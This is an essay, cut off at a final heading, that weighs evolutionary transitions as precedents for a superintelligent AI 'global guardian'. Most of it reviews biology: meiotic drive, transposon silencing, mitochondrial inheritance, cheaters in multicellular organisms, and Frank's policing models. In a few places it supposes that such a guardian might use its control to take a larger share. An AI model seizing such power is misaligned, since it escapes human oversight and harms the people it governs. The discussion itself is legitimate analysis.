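# Major evolutionary transitions as precedents for a global guardian

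## Major transitions and the idea of a global guardian

In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced on their own become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. This has happened several times in the history of life. Genes that had copied themselves separately came to share genomes, single cells became the cells of animals and plants, and solitary insects became the queens and workers of colonies. The parts once competed with each other, and to some degree they still do. A cell in a human body can multiply at the expense of its neighbors, and a worker bee can lay her own eggs. A body or colony holds together only if something limits what its parts can gain this way.

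Some writers on the future of civilization see the major transitions as a precedent for a global guardian. States restrain violence among their citizens, but nothing comparable restrains the states themselves, or whoever may one day control a sufficiently dangerous technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A guardian is a singleton whose task is to stop any agent within civilization from endangering the whole. Its proponents usually imagine a superintelligent AI in the role, meaning a system far more capable than any human. The question is whether, if bodies and colonies arose by restraining competition among their parts, a civilization should do the same through one guardian.

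The answer depends on how the restraint arose in the biological cases, which biologists describe using terms such as cheater, policing and relatedness. A cheater is a part that gains at the expense of the whole by escaping or exploiting its rules. Policing is anything that reduces what a part can gain by competing against the other parts, including random allocation as well as punishment. For example, when an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes of each pair normally have an equal chance of ending up in any one of them, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Relatedness measures how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. It is 1 between clones, one half between full siblings in most animals, and zero between strangers.

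### Which events count

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the subject its name in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. They listed eight events:

- replicating molecules came together in compartments
- independent genes joined into chromosomes
- DNA and proteins took over the work that RNA had done alone
- simple bacteria-like cells gave rise to the complex cells of animals, plants and fungi
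- sexual populations arose from asexual clones
- single-celled organisms gave rise to multicellular ones
- solitary animals gave rise to colonies with sterile castes
- primate societies gave rise to human societies with language

In *The major evolutionary transitions*, a summary for the journal *Nature*, Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995) grouped the events on their list as "changes in the way information is stored and transmitted". They also wrote that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to grow more complex with time, and no evidence that lineages in general do so. People who discuss a "next" transition tend to overlook this. The listed transitions were rare events in a few lineages, and bacteria and similar organisms still dominate the planet.

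Many biologists have since narrowed the list to events that produced a new kind of individual, which removes sex and the genetic code. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions. First, units that could replicate alone before the transition can afterwards replicate only as part of the larger unit. Second, the larger unit has so little internal conflict that biologists can treat it as a single individual maximizing its own fitness, or reproductive success. A group can meet only one of these conditions. Some aphid colonies have soldiers and little internal conflict, but their breeding females do not need the soldiers. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* depend completely on their colonies, yet between 5 and 14 percent of individuals compete wastefully to become queens.

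Human societies fail on both counts in this scheme. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, nonetheless kept societies with language on a revised list that dropped sex and added plastids, the photosynthetic bodies inside plant cells. Under the narrower standard, as Wilmsen and Kost (2026) describe it in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, natural selection no longer acts on the parts individually once a transition is complete, because fitness has become a property of the whole. A guardian that merely kept the peace among people who still lived and raised children independently would not end selection on individuals.

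The biologist David Queller distinguished fraternal from egalitarian transitions, a distinction that bears directly on the guardian. In fraternal transitions, similar units join or stay joined. They are usually kin, such as the cells that descend from one fertilized egg or the daughters of one queen. They gain at first from numbers and divide the labor later. In egalitarian transitions, different and unrelated units combine abilities they already have. The complex cell began this way, when one microbe took in another whose descendants survive as mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Szathmáry names kinship as the main control on conflict in fraternal transitions and fairness in reproduction as the main control in egalitarian ones.

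A sterile body cell loses nothing genetically by serving the egg or sperm cells that carry its genes, but a mitochondrion has no such stake in the genes of the nucleus. A world of about eight billion people, nearly all strangers to each other, is much closer to the mitochondrion's egalitarian case, so whatever restrains competition there cannot rest on kinship. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* (Kümmerli, 2011) starts from the same premise, that where relatedness is low, cooperation often survives only through mechanisms such as policing and punishment.

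### Selection between wholes and within them

Why does competition among parts threaten a whole at all, and what does policing change? A small example with invented numbers shows both.

In a simple example, twenty individuals live in two groups of ten. One group has eight cooperators and two cheaters, and the other has two cooperators and eight cheaters. Each individual leaves 2 offspring, plus 5 times the share of cooperators in its group, minus 1 if it is a cooperator. Cooperation therefore helps everybody in the group, but only the cooperators give up one offspring to provide it.

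| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring per cooperator | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Offspring per cheater | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Cooperators among all offspring | 40 of 52 (77%) | 4 of 28 (14%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

Cheaters do better than cooperators inside each group, so the cooperators' share falls in both. But their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 55 percent, because most of them live in the cooperative group, which leaves 52 offspring while the other leaves 28. They gain more from that group's success than they lose to cheaters.

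The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates these two effects. The change in the average level of a trait is the sum of two terms. The between-group term measures how far groups with more of the trait outproduce groups with less of it. The within-group term is the average change inside the groups, with more productive groups counting for more. In the example, the cooperative group's share of cooperators is 0.3 above average, and it leaves 5.2 offspring per head against a general average of 4. The other group is below both averages by the same amounts. The between-group term is therefore 0.3 × 1.2 ÷ 4, or +0.09. The within-group term is −0.04, and the two add up to the rise of 0.05.

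With complete policing, every member of a group gets the group's average number of offspring, 5.2 in one group and 2.8 in the other. Cheaters no longer gain an advantage over cooperators in their own group, so the within-group term disappears. The between-group term is unchanged, and cooperators reach 59 percent because the group with more of them produces more offspring. This happens without any change in individuals' dispositions.

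That difference is essential. If all twenty individuals, half of them cooperators, form one undivided population, each cooperator leaves 3.5 offspring and each cheater leaves 4.5, so the cooperators' share falls to about 44 percent. Policing can stop this decline and hold them at 50 percent, but without a second group nothing raises their share. The same limitation would apply to any whole without rivals. Even with two groups, cheaters eventually take over both if the groups stay isolated, so selection between groups lasts only if groups keep dying, splitting or re-forming.

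In this example, the average cooperator lives in a group where 68 percent are cooperators (counting itself), and the average cheater in one where 32 percent are. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness within groups. A cooperator loses 1 by helping but gains 5 × 0.36, or 1.8, from being in a group with more cooperators. This is a case of the rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton formulated in the 1960s, under which helping spreads when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. In the undivided population, cooperators and cheaters interact with the same proportion of cooperators, so relatedness is zero and a cooperator loses 1 with no offsetting gain.

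### Frank's model of policing

That example assumed that policing already existed and took nothing from those who did it. In nature, individuals that police give up some of their own fitness while the whole group benefits, so they face the same problem as any other cooperator. Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, worked out when group members would evolve to police despite this loss. *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank, 1995) presented the model in a short note, and *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (Frank, 1996) went through the algebra again because correspondents had found it confusing.

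He begins with a group that has no policing. Let *z* be one member's selfishness, meaning how hard it competes for the group's resources, and let *Z* be the average selfishness in its group. The member's fitness is

(*z*/*Z*)(1 − *Z*)

The fraction *z*/*Z* is the member's share compared with an average member's, so a member that competes harder than its neighbors gets a larger share. The factor 1 − *Z* is the amount the group has to divide, and it shrinks as members compete harder. The standard illustration is herders on a common pasture, who each gain by adding animals but together make the grass worse for everyone.

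Suppose a mutation makes one member slightly more selfish. That member's share grows, but its relatives in the group tend to carry the same mutation, so the group's average selfishness also rises, by *r* for every unit of increase in the member's own, where *r* is relatedness. Selfishness stops changing when the gain in share offsets the loss in the total to be shared. This happens when (1 − *r*)/*Z* = 1, so selfishness settles at 1 − *r*. Substituting this value into the formula gives every member a fitness of *r*.

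Clones therefore show complete self-restraint and reach the maximum fitness of 1. In a group of ten strangers, *r* is one tenth rather than zero, because each individual makes up a tenth of its own group. Selfishness settles at 0.9, and fitness falls to a tenth of the maximum.

Frank then adds a second trait, *a*, the effort that a member puts into policing, with *A* as the group average and *c* as the cost per unit of effort. Fitness becomes

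[*A* − *ca* + (1 − *A*)*z*/*Z*] [1 − (1 − *A*)*Z*]

Policing now makes members divide a fraction *A* of the group's resources equally, but they still compete for the remaining 1 − *A*. The term *ca* is what the individual gives up to contribute to policing. In the second bracket, selfishness harms the group only to the extent that policing fails to suppress it.

The test is whether a rare mutant that polices can do better than its neighbors in a population where nobody does. If it puts in a small effort *δ*, the average effort in its group is *rδ*, since relatives share the mutation at the rate *r*. Selfishness is still at 1 − *r*. The mutant's fitness is then

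(1 − *cδ*) [1 − (1 − *rδ*)(1 − *r*)]

and the second bracket simplifies to *r*[1 + *δ*(1 − *r*)]. Everyone else has fitness *r*. Dividing both by *r* and ignoring terms in *δ*² leaves a short condition: policing spreads when *r* < 1 − *c*.

Lower relatedness therefore makes it easier for policing to get started, even though policing benefits the group and those benefits count for more among relatives. The mutant's gain carries a factor of *r*, but the fitness it starts from is also *r*, so the two cancel and leave 1 − *r*, the amount of selfishness there is to suppress. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing adds little, while less related individuals start with such low fitness that even a modest improvement outweighs the cost. For example, a mutant that polices fully at a cost of 0.25 raises its fitness from 0.10 to about 0.14 where relatedness is 0.1, but lowers it from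 0.90 to about 0.74 where relatedness is 0.9.

The cancellation depends on how the formula counts the fitness lost to policing. In Frank's formula a policing individual gives up a proportion of its fitness, so it loses very little in a ruined group of strangers, where fitness is already low. El Mouden, West and Gardner, in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, dropped the assumption that policing reduces fitness less where selfishness prevails, and found that selection then favors policing only at intermediate relatedness. A small change to Frank's algebra roughly illustrates their result. If the mutant loses a fixed amount *cδ* instead of a proportion, the condition becomes *r*(1 − *r*) > *c*. With *c* at 0.1, policing can then spread only when relatedness is between about 0.11 and 0.89, which just excludes the group of ten strangers, whereas in Frank's version it can spread at any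 relatedness below 0.9. In a group of a million strangers, *c* would have to be less than about a millionth. Low relatedness therefore creates the need for policing, but whether it also leads policing to evolve depends on who bears the loss of fitness and how large that loss is.

One possible answer is that the stronger members do the policing. Frank extended the model to members with unequal resources and found that small inequalities cause large differences in behavior. With a policing cost of 0.1, and half the group 7.5 percent above the average in resources and half 7.5 percent below it, the stronger half doubles its policing and the weaker half does none. In his words, "the well endowed take over social control". These stronger members are the nearest thing in the model to a guardian, and they are benign, since they spend their whole surplus on policing and end up with the same fitness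 as everybody else. But policing in the model can only make the division of resources fairer. A strong member cannot use its control over the others to take a larger share, whereas a human or artificial guardian might well be able to.

*Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) describes a more unequal relationship, domestication, in which a powerful host controls the smaller organisms that live inside it. A host benefits immediately from blocking behavior that harms it. But sometimes control benefits the host only later, after the smaller organisms have evolved to compete less. In that case, selection favors control, even by a dominant host, only if groups of hosts compete strongly enough with each other.

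The model also implies that members can become more competitive once policing has spread. If competing has no cost to them, they put more and more effort into it, because part of the effort now goes into evading the police. For ten strangers and a policing cost of 0.1, selfishness climbs from 0.9 to about 10. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure does no harm until someone brings it to the surface. If competing does have a cost, strong policing makes most competitive effort a waste, and selfishness tends to decline. In this model, whether a long enforced peace would leave members more or less dangerous if enforcement failed depends on how costly it is for them to keep trying to evade it.

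### How general is enforcement?

In 1995 Frank concluded from this work that self-restraint among kin is not sufficient and that increasing social complexity requires mutual policing. By 2003 he described the repression of competition as the second major force in the evolution of cooperation, alongside kin selection. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, extended the claim to every level of life, from genomes to partnerships between species.

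They define enforcement as an action that evolves, at least in part, to reduce selfish behavior within a cooperative alliance. This is narrower than policing, which also includes arrangements that limit competition by accident. To compare very different cases, they add up the selfishness an individual experiences from its partners, weighting each partner by how much the two interact. An individual can lower this sum by interacting more with less selfish partners or by changing how its partners behave. Fig trees do something like the first when they drop fruit containing the larvae of wasps that failed to pollinate them. Among superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds in which some adults help others to breed, breeding males punish helpers that experimenters have prevented from helping.

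Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can include only systems in which somebody has looked for enforcement. They therefore built mathematical models of systems ranging from early replicating molecules to flowers and their pollinators. Enforcement evolved in every model over a wide range of conditions, though high fitness costs could prevent it. The models show that enforcement can evolve almost anywhere, but not that it was the main cause of cooperation. Comparisons between related species come closer to showing this. Across fig species, and across species of ants, bees and wasps, more effective enforcement is associated with more cooperation.

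West and colleagues argue that repression of competition played a much smaller part in the transitions, at least in those that joined members of one species. Permanent multicellularity evolved only where the cells of a group were clones. Insect colonies with a permanent worker caste evolved only where the offspring of a strictly monogamous pair, or of an asexual mother, stayed home to help. Such groups had little competition to repress, and policing among workers mostly evolved later. West and colleagues also doubt that selection often produces complete repression, since each increase in policing tends to bring a smaller benefit and evolution is likely to stop partway.

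These positions conflict less than they appear to, because West and colleagues ask how new individuals came into being, while Ågren and colleagues ask what keeps cooperation going, whether or not a new individual results. The Hawaiian bobtail squid illustrates the difference. It houses glowing bacteria that help it hunt and hide, and each generation collects them anew from the sea. The squid excludes bacteria that do not glow so effectively that Ågren and colleagues consider the partnership as cooperative as a single organism, yet West and colleagues list it among those that have not made a major transition. Good policing therefore does not require the partners to merge. This helps the case for a guardian, because a civilization would not have to become an organism to be peaceful. It also weakens the appeal to precedent, because the clearest transitions among like units began with kinship,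 which a civilization cannot supply.

Biologists still disagree about how much conflict mattered at the start of the major transitions. Jacobus Boomsma has argued that conflict and its resolution played a minimal role. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts this for multicellular bodies, because the first clusters of cells were clones that had divided too few times for mutations to create conflict between them. He rejects it for insect colonies. A daughter is as closely related to her full siblings as to her own offspring, so she has no genetic reason to resist helping to raise them, but she and her sisters still have conflicting interests over which of them should replace the queen if the queen weakens or dies.

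Bourke also points out that the clones could come together to form bodies without conflict because earlier transitions had already dealt with conflicts inside each cell, caused by genes that copy themselves around the genome, chromosomes that bias their own passage into eggs and sperm, and mitochondria whose interests differ from those of the nucleus.

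## How genomes restrain selfish genes and organelles

Genes in the same body share its fate, but they can still compete over which of them reach the next generation. Fair meiosis limits this competition. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and it is fair when paired chromosomes have an equal chance of entering each one, as they normally do. A gene then reaches half of the offspring on average, so it normally leaves more copies only if the organism has more offspring. Frank calls fair meiosis perhaps the first biological problem that anyone understood as repression of competition. He compares it to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose fair rules because they do not know what position in society they will hold.

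### Genes that break the rule

Some genes reach more than half of a carrier's offspring, a pattern biologists call meiotic drive. One of the best-studied examples is the *t* haplotype of house mice, a block of genes occupying about a third of chromosome 17. In breeding experiments described in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, fathers with one copy of the block passed it to 89.7 percent of 175 offspring. Mothers with one copy passed it to 51.8 percent of 203, which is consistent with chance.

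A carrier male makes equal numbers of sperm with and without the block. According to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026), genes in the block act early in sperm development, when their products can reach both kinds of sperm. These products disturb a protein that controls the beating of the tail. Sperm with the block also make a variant of that protein, which stays inside them and partly restores their swimming. The other sperm swim badly and are less likely to fertilize an egg.

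Averaged over both sexes, a carrier passes the block to about 70 percent of its offspring, compared with 50 percent for an ordinary gene. While the block is rare, it becomes 1.4 times as common each generation, and it would spread even if carriers had a quarter fewer offspring than other mice. It does not spread to every mouse because mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant. At most about 30 percent of the mice in a population carry it.

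### The parliament of genes

In his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, the biologist Egbert Leigh offered an explanation for why such genes do not ruin the organisms that carry them. A gene that spreads by harming the organism also reduces how many copies its other genes leave. Selection therefore favors any mutation in those other genes that suppresses the selfish one, and because they are far more numerous, such a mutation is likely to arise. In a later passage that Frank quotes, Leigh compared the genome to a parliament that prevents "cabals of a few" from profiting at the expense of the commonwealth.

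Suppressors of selfish genes spread through natural selection, without the deliberation that the metaphor suggests. An animal that carries both a selfish gene and its suppressor leaves more offspring than one that carries the selfish gene alone, so the suppressor becomes more common.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested the argument with mathematical models. They considered a distorter, a gene that gains by shifting some trait of the organism away from its best value, for example by causing it to have too many daughters. A carrier passes the distorter to a share (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring, where *t* is 0 under fair meiosis and 1 if every offspring inherits it. The distortion also costs the carrier a fraction *c* of its offspring. The distorter spreads when

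*c* < *t*(1 − *c*)

or, in words, when the carrier loses fewer offspring than the distorter gains through its extra transmission. A distorter that reaches 70 percent of offspring has a *t* of 0.4, so it can spread at any cost below about 29 percent.

A suppressor elsewhere in the genome cancels the distortion but reduces the organism's offspring by a fraction *s*. It spreads when *s* < *c*. Silencing a single gene probably reduces offspring only slightly, so only distorters that do little harm escape suppression. Once the suppressor is common, the distorter has lost its advantage while its carriers still lose a fraction *s* of their offspring, so it disappears. Weak distorters also tend to become stronger, because selection favors variants that distort more and so reach more offspring, until the harm passes the threshold and a suppressor spreads.

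This assumes that a suppressor soon arises. Scott and West therefore also modeled genomes in which new distorters and suppressors keep appearing by mutation. If both appear at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over time is roughly

*k* × *θ*/(1 − *θ*)

where *k* is the distortion that one unsuppressed distorter causes and *θ* is the share of the genome that would gain from it. A small cabal produces distorters rarely, and the large remainder produces suppressors quickly. In women, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters are those on the X chromosomes and those outside the nucleus, about 4 percent of the total. The average distortion would then be about 4 percent of *k*. If half the genome gained, suppression would not reduce the average at all. The number of genes makes no difference by itself, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors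 in the same proportion. What protects the organism is that nearly all of its genes lose from the distortion.

The models leave out transposable elements, which multiply within the genome, and drivers that, like the *t* haplotype, gain only by disabling rival sperm. They do cover drivers that distort the sex ratio, such as *Dox*, a gene on the X chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. *Dox* disrupts the development of sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so that more than 80 percent of a male's offspring are daughters. Biologists rarely see this because *Nmy*, a gene on another chromosome, silences *Dox*. According to Presgraves and colleagues, *Nmy* is an altered copy of *Dox*. Its RNA folds back on itself, and the cell cuts it into short pieces that match *Dox* RNA and lead to the destruction of that RNA. Several other suppressors also began as copies of the drivers they silence.

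Suppression sometimes fails to appear even where models suggest it should. The *t* haplotype has probably existed for 1.5 to 2 million years, according to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, yet Presgraves and colleagues know of no confirmed suppressor despite extensive searches. They consider it unclear why some drivers readily give rise to suppressors and others do not. It is also hard to tell how often suppression succeeds, because a silenced driver has no visible effect until someone crosses its carriers with a population that lacks the suppressor.

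### Silencing transposable elements

Transposable elements, or transposons, are stretches of DNA that insert themselves at new places in the genome. They can become more common even when they damage the organism, because copies on several chromosomes reach more offspring than a single copy would. Biologists were able to observe this spread almost from the start in the *P* element of fruit flies. The element is absent from strains of *Drosophila melanogaster* collected around 1950 but present in most of those from around 1980, according to *On the origin of the P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans* (Wierzbicki, Pianezza and colleagues, 2025). The element probably came from *Drosophila willistoni*, a species of Central and South America, and later invaded *D. simulans* between about 2006 and 2014.

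When males with the *P* element mate with females from old laboratory strains that never had it, many of the offspring have malformed ovaries or testes, carry new mutations or are sterile. The reverse cross produces normal offspring because females with the element supply their eggs with piRNAs, small RNA molecules that match the element and suppress its activity (Griffin, Harney and colleagues, 2026, *The impact of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis on the male germline*).

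In the prevailing account, this defense begins when a transposon that keeps inserting itself at new places eventually lands, by chance, in one of the regions whose RNA the cell turns into piRNAs. These regions make up about 3.5 percent of the fly's genome. From then on, the cell makes piRNAs against that transposon. Ågren and colleagues report that populations of *D. melanogaster* in the Americas evolved silencing of the *P* element in less than 40 years.

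*Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions* (Beaumont, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment that introduced the P-element into three populations of 250 flies and tracked them for more than 100 generations. In two populations, large numbers of piRNAs appeared between generations 25 and 40, and the element leveled off at 20 to 26 copies per genome. The third never developed this defense, yet the element stopped at about 7 copies. Nearly all of those copies had lost part of their DNA and could no longer make the enzyme that moves the element. They stalled the invasion by using the enzyme from intact copies, and some may also have blocked it. By the end, only about 2 percent of the copies were intact.

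Other populations have fared worse. Beaumont and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the defense failed to develop and the flies' fitness fell sharply, and one in which an invaded population died out. The plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control of one class of transposons, and Ågren and colleagues note that it now has more transposon DNA than related species have in their entire genomes. Cells may also have a limited capacity for silencing. They use much of the same machinery against drivers and transposons, so Presgraves and colleagues suggest that suppressing more of one could leave less capacity to suppress the other.

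### Mitochondria and one-parent inheritance

Mitochondria carry some DNA of their own and multiply inside the cell. If an embryo received them from both parents, two unrelated lineages would share one cell, and the one that copied itself faster could displace the other even if it supplied less energy. In most species, offspring inherit mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother in animals. This prevents competition between the lineages instead of punishing it, and keeps the mitochondria closely related.

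It is less obvious how such a rule could have evolved. As Frank explains, the biologist Rolf Hoekstra objected that a cell gains nothing right away by keeping out one parent's mitochondria, since the remaining ones become less selfish only over many generations. One answer is that keeping out one parent's mitochondria also keeps out parasites that spread when cells fuse. Another is that mitochondria may compete harder as soon as they meet unrelated ones, so keeping them apart would have an immediate benefit.

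Ågren and colleagues modeled early organisms whose sex cells were all the same size and contributed equally to the embryo. Selfish mitochondria evolved readily in the model, and one-parent inheritance evolved in response. The green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* offers some indirect support. Its two mating types produce sex cells of equal size, but one type passes on the mitochondria and the other the chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis. The two organelles may therefore have caused separate conflicts, each with its own solution.

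But one-parent inheritance created a new conflict. Mitochondria that pass only through mothers gain nothing from a male's offspring. Many plants produce both seeds and pollen, and a mitochondrial mutation that stops pollen production can spread if it also makes the plant produce more seeds. Genes in the nucleus pass through pollen as well as seeds, so selection favors nuclear mutations that restore pollen production. In the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*, this male sterility is rare in the wild but appears in crosses with a related species, which separate the mitochondria from the nuclear genes that suppress it. Animal mitochondria cause less conflict, possibly because most of their genes have moved to the nucleus and only a dozen or so remain.

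### The butterflies of Samoa

*Wolbachia* bacteria live inside the cells of many insects and, like mitochondria, pass from mothers to offspring. Some strains kill male embryos. This does not reduce the bacteria's transmission, since males do not pass them on, and it can help the infected sisters, which face less competition for food and may eat their dead brothers' eggs. *Sex determination systems as the interface between male-killing bacteria and their hosts* (Hornett, Kageyama and Hurst, 2022) describes an extreme case in the butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina*. In Samoa in 2001, 99 percent of females carried a male-killing strain, and there was one male for every 100 females.

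Under those conditions the average male has 100 times as many offspring as the average female, so a butterfly gene that lets sons survive has an enormous advantage. Such a gene spread, and in fewer than ten generations, by 2006, the sexes were close to equal in number. But the skewed sex ratio had lasted at least a century before that, and on Tahiti it has persisted since at least 1930 without any suppressor.

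*Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina* (Reynolds, Hornett and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the delay arose because suppression required changes in several parts of the genome at once. It found that a single region on one chromosome was enough. The necessary mutation may just be very rare. The mutation that rescued the Samoan population probably evolved elsewhere and arrived with an immigrant butterfly. The rescue was incomplete, because infected males now survive but have no viable offspring with uninfected females, which still favors the bacteria.

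### No central authority, and no complete victory

None of these controls depends on a central authority. *Nmy* arose from a copy of the gene it silences, and the defense against the *P* element begins when a copy happens to land in the right region. The nucleus is not a central authority either, because it contains drivers and transposons as well as their suppressors. Genomes are therefore a better precedent for decentralized policing than for a guardian. Their controls also depend on nearly all the parts losing when one of them cheats, a condition that a civilization may not meet.

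Genomes have not got rid of their cheaters either. Ågren and colleagues estimate that about half of the human genome derives from transposable elements. Many of these sequences are now inactive, and some have acquired useful functions, but they are there because they multiplied faster than genomes removed them. Organisms can function well despite this, and when control fails badly enough to destroy one population of flies, other populations survive. A guardian responsible for the only civilization would have to meet a much stricter standard.

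## How multicellular bodies align their cells

An adult human body contains roughly 30 trillion cells, and almost none of them will leave descendants in the next generation. Skin, liver and nerve cells support the few eggs or sperm that do, and die with the body. Among the single-celled ancestors of animals, each cell reproduced by dividing. Four features of bodies help explain the change. A body usually grows from one cell, and many animals separate their reproductive cells from the rest early in development. Many of the remaining cells can divide only a limited number of times, and cells that are damaged or out of place often self-destruct.

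### Growth from a single cell

In biology, a bottleneck is a stage at which a whole organism or group is reduced to one cell or a few founders. In animals this is the fertilized egg. Every cell in the body descends from it, so apart from new mutations the cells are genetically identical and their relatedness is 1. Under Hamilton's rule, selection then favors a cell that stops dividing whenever this increases the body's reproduction overall, so the cells gain no evolutionary advantage by competing with each other.

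A new mutation can make cheating advantageous again, because the mutant cell now differs genetically from its neighbors. Suppose the mutation makes cells multiply in a way that harms the body. The mutants benefit as long as the normal cells around them do the body's work. But if a mutant becomes an egg, the next body consists entirely of mutants. It has no normal cells to exploit, so it competes poorly with other bodies. In terms of the Price equation, the single-cell bottleneck removes nearly all the variation within each new body and turns it into variation between bodies, where selection works against cheaters.

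Bodies formed by separate cells coming together lack this protection. The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a slime mold, lives in the soil as single cells that eat bacteria. When food runs out, the amoebae gather into a fruiting body. About 20 percent of them die forming a stalk, which lifts the other 80 percent, now spores, so they can disperse. A rare mutant whose cells all became spores would leave 1.25 times as many spores as its neighbors. If the spores mix before the next fruiting body forms, the mutant's descendants join normal cells again and can keep relying on them to build the stalk.

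### Cheaters in mixed groups

Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues created these conditions in an experiment published in 2011. They started 24 lines of *Dictyostelium* from one laboratory strain. In each of 31 rounds, a million thoroughly mixed spores hatched, fed, multiplied and formed fruiting bodies, and the spores from those bodies began the next round. After about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines had evolved to cheat their ancestor when the two shared a fruiting body. Clones that could no longer make a fruiting body, which were absent at the start, made up 31 percent of the average line and 69 percent of the worst. Mixtures with more of these clones produced fewer spores.

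Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, sequenced the genomes of these lines. They found mutations in 29 genes, nearly all of which had mutated only once. The exception, *grlG*, had 15 different mutations, which suggests that losing the gene was an advantage. In a parallel experiment that prevented the amoebae from forming fruiting bodies, the non-fruiting mutants hardly increased, so their advantage came from the multicellular stage, most likely from cheating.

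Nobody has found such mutants in wild populations, where most fruiting bodies consist of one clone or nearly so. Their effect on fruiting bodies may also limit their spread. *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success* (2024) reports that cheaters shorten the stalks of the fruiting bodies they share with normal cells, which probably makes those bodies worse at dispersing spores. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* (2010), Saxer, Brock and colleagues kept mixtures of eight wild strains for ten rounds at either high or low relatedness. One strain prevailed in all twelve high-relatedness populations and three predominated in the twelve low-relatedness ones, but cheating did not explain this effect of relatedness.

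The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* also forms fruiting bodies when it starves. Tens of thousands of cells gather, but only a small minority become spores, so a cheater can gain far more than in *Dictyostelium*. In one experiment, a strain that develops poorly on its own made up 1 percent of the starting cells but about 25 percent of the spores (*Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development*). *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (Schaal, Manhes and Velicer, 2024) reports that cheaters have repeatedly spread fast in laboratory populations, and that some of those populations crashed or died out.

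Schaal and her coauthors also found that cheaters' success depends on how well fed the cells were beforehand. They grew each strain on either plentiful or scarce food, then mixed one part cheaters with nine parts normal cells. The cheaters' advantage generally shrank or disappeared if either strain had grown on scarce food. Laboratory cultures are usually well fed, so cheaters may succeed less often in soil than in the laboratory.

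Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, compared high and low relatedness under otherwise identical conditions, which none of the experiments above did. They used the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, whose colonies are networks of filaments. Neighboring colonies can fuse, and their nuclei then mix and compete to enter the spores. They kept eight lines of a normal strain and eight of a mutant strain that cannot fuse, and transferred spores to fresh plates 31 times. The non-fusing lines produced as many spores at the end as at the beginning. Spore production fell in all eight fusing lines, on average to a third of its starting level.

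Every fusing line contained cheaters that grew poorly alone but did well when fused with normal colonies. Two of them produced about 7 and 64 times fewer spores than their ancestor when grown alone. When the researchers paired three cheaters with a strain they could not fuse with, the cheaters no longer had a significant advantage. But after another ten transfers, seven of the eight lines still contained both cheaters and normal types, and in at least one of them the cheater did well only while it was rare.

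Both treatments passed through single-celled spores at every transfer, so a bottleneck protects a body only if the cells that grow from it don't fuse with unrelated cells. Wild *Neurospora* colonies carry highly variable recognition genes that restrict fusion to close relatives, and Bastiaans and colleagues note that the vast majority of organisms able to fuse have a similar system.

### The comparison across species

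These experiments lasted months, so they cannot show whether cheating kept aggregating species from becoming true bodies over evolutionary time. Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, looked for evidence in 168 living species from 17 of the 25 known origins of multicellularity. In 149 species, groups form when daughter cells stay together after division, so the cells in each group are clones. In the other 19, separate cells aggregate. The researchers then examined which species are obligately multicellular, meaning they cannot complete their life cycle as single cells.

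Nine of the 12 clonal lineages had become obligately multicellular, and none of the five aggregating lineages had. If both ways of forming groups were equally likely to lead to obligate multicellularity, all nine would be clonal only about once in 110 times. The study's own test, which accounts for shared ancestry among the species, gave an even stronger result. Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Their groups contained about 100 times as many cells, but species varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

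Five aggregating lineages is a small sample, and relatedness within their groups can be very high. It can reach 0.98 in *Dictyostelium*, at which a cell should sacrifice itself if the others gain only about 2 percent more than it loses. Fisher and colleagues attribute the gap to cells that land among unrelated cells. Such cells may do better alone, so selection preserves the ability to live alone, and a species that keeps this ability has not made the transition. But aggregating species also tend to feed as scattered single cells and gather only when conditions turn bad, which could keep them from depending on the group even if cheating were never a problem.

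Growth from one cell may also make cells easier to coordinate, because they share a developmental history. Coordination affects how many kinds of cell a body can make, but Fisher and colleagues do not think it explains why selection would favor cells that give up reproduction.

### Separate germ lines, limits on division and cell death

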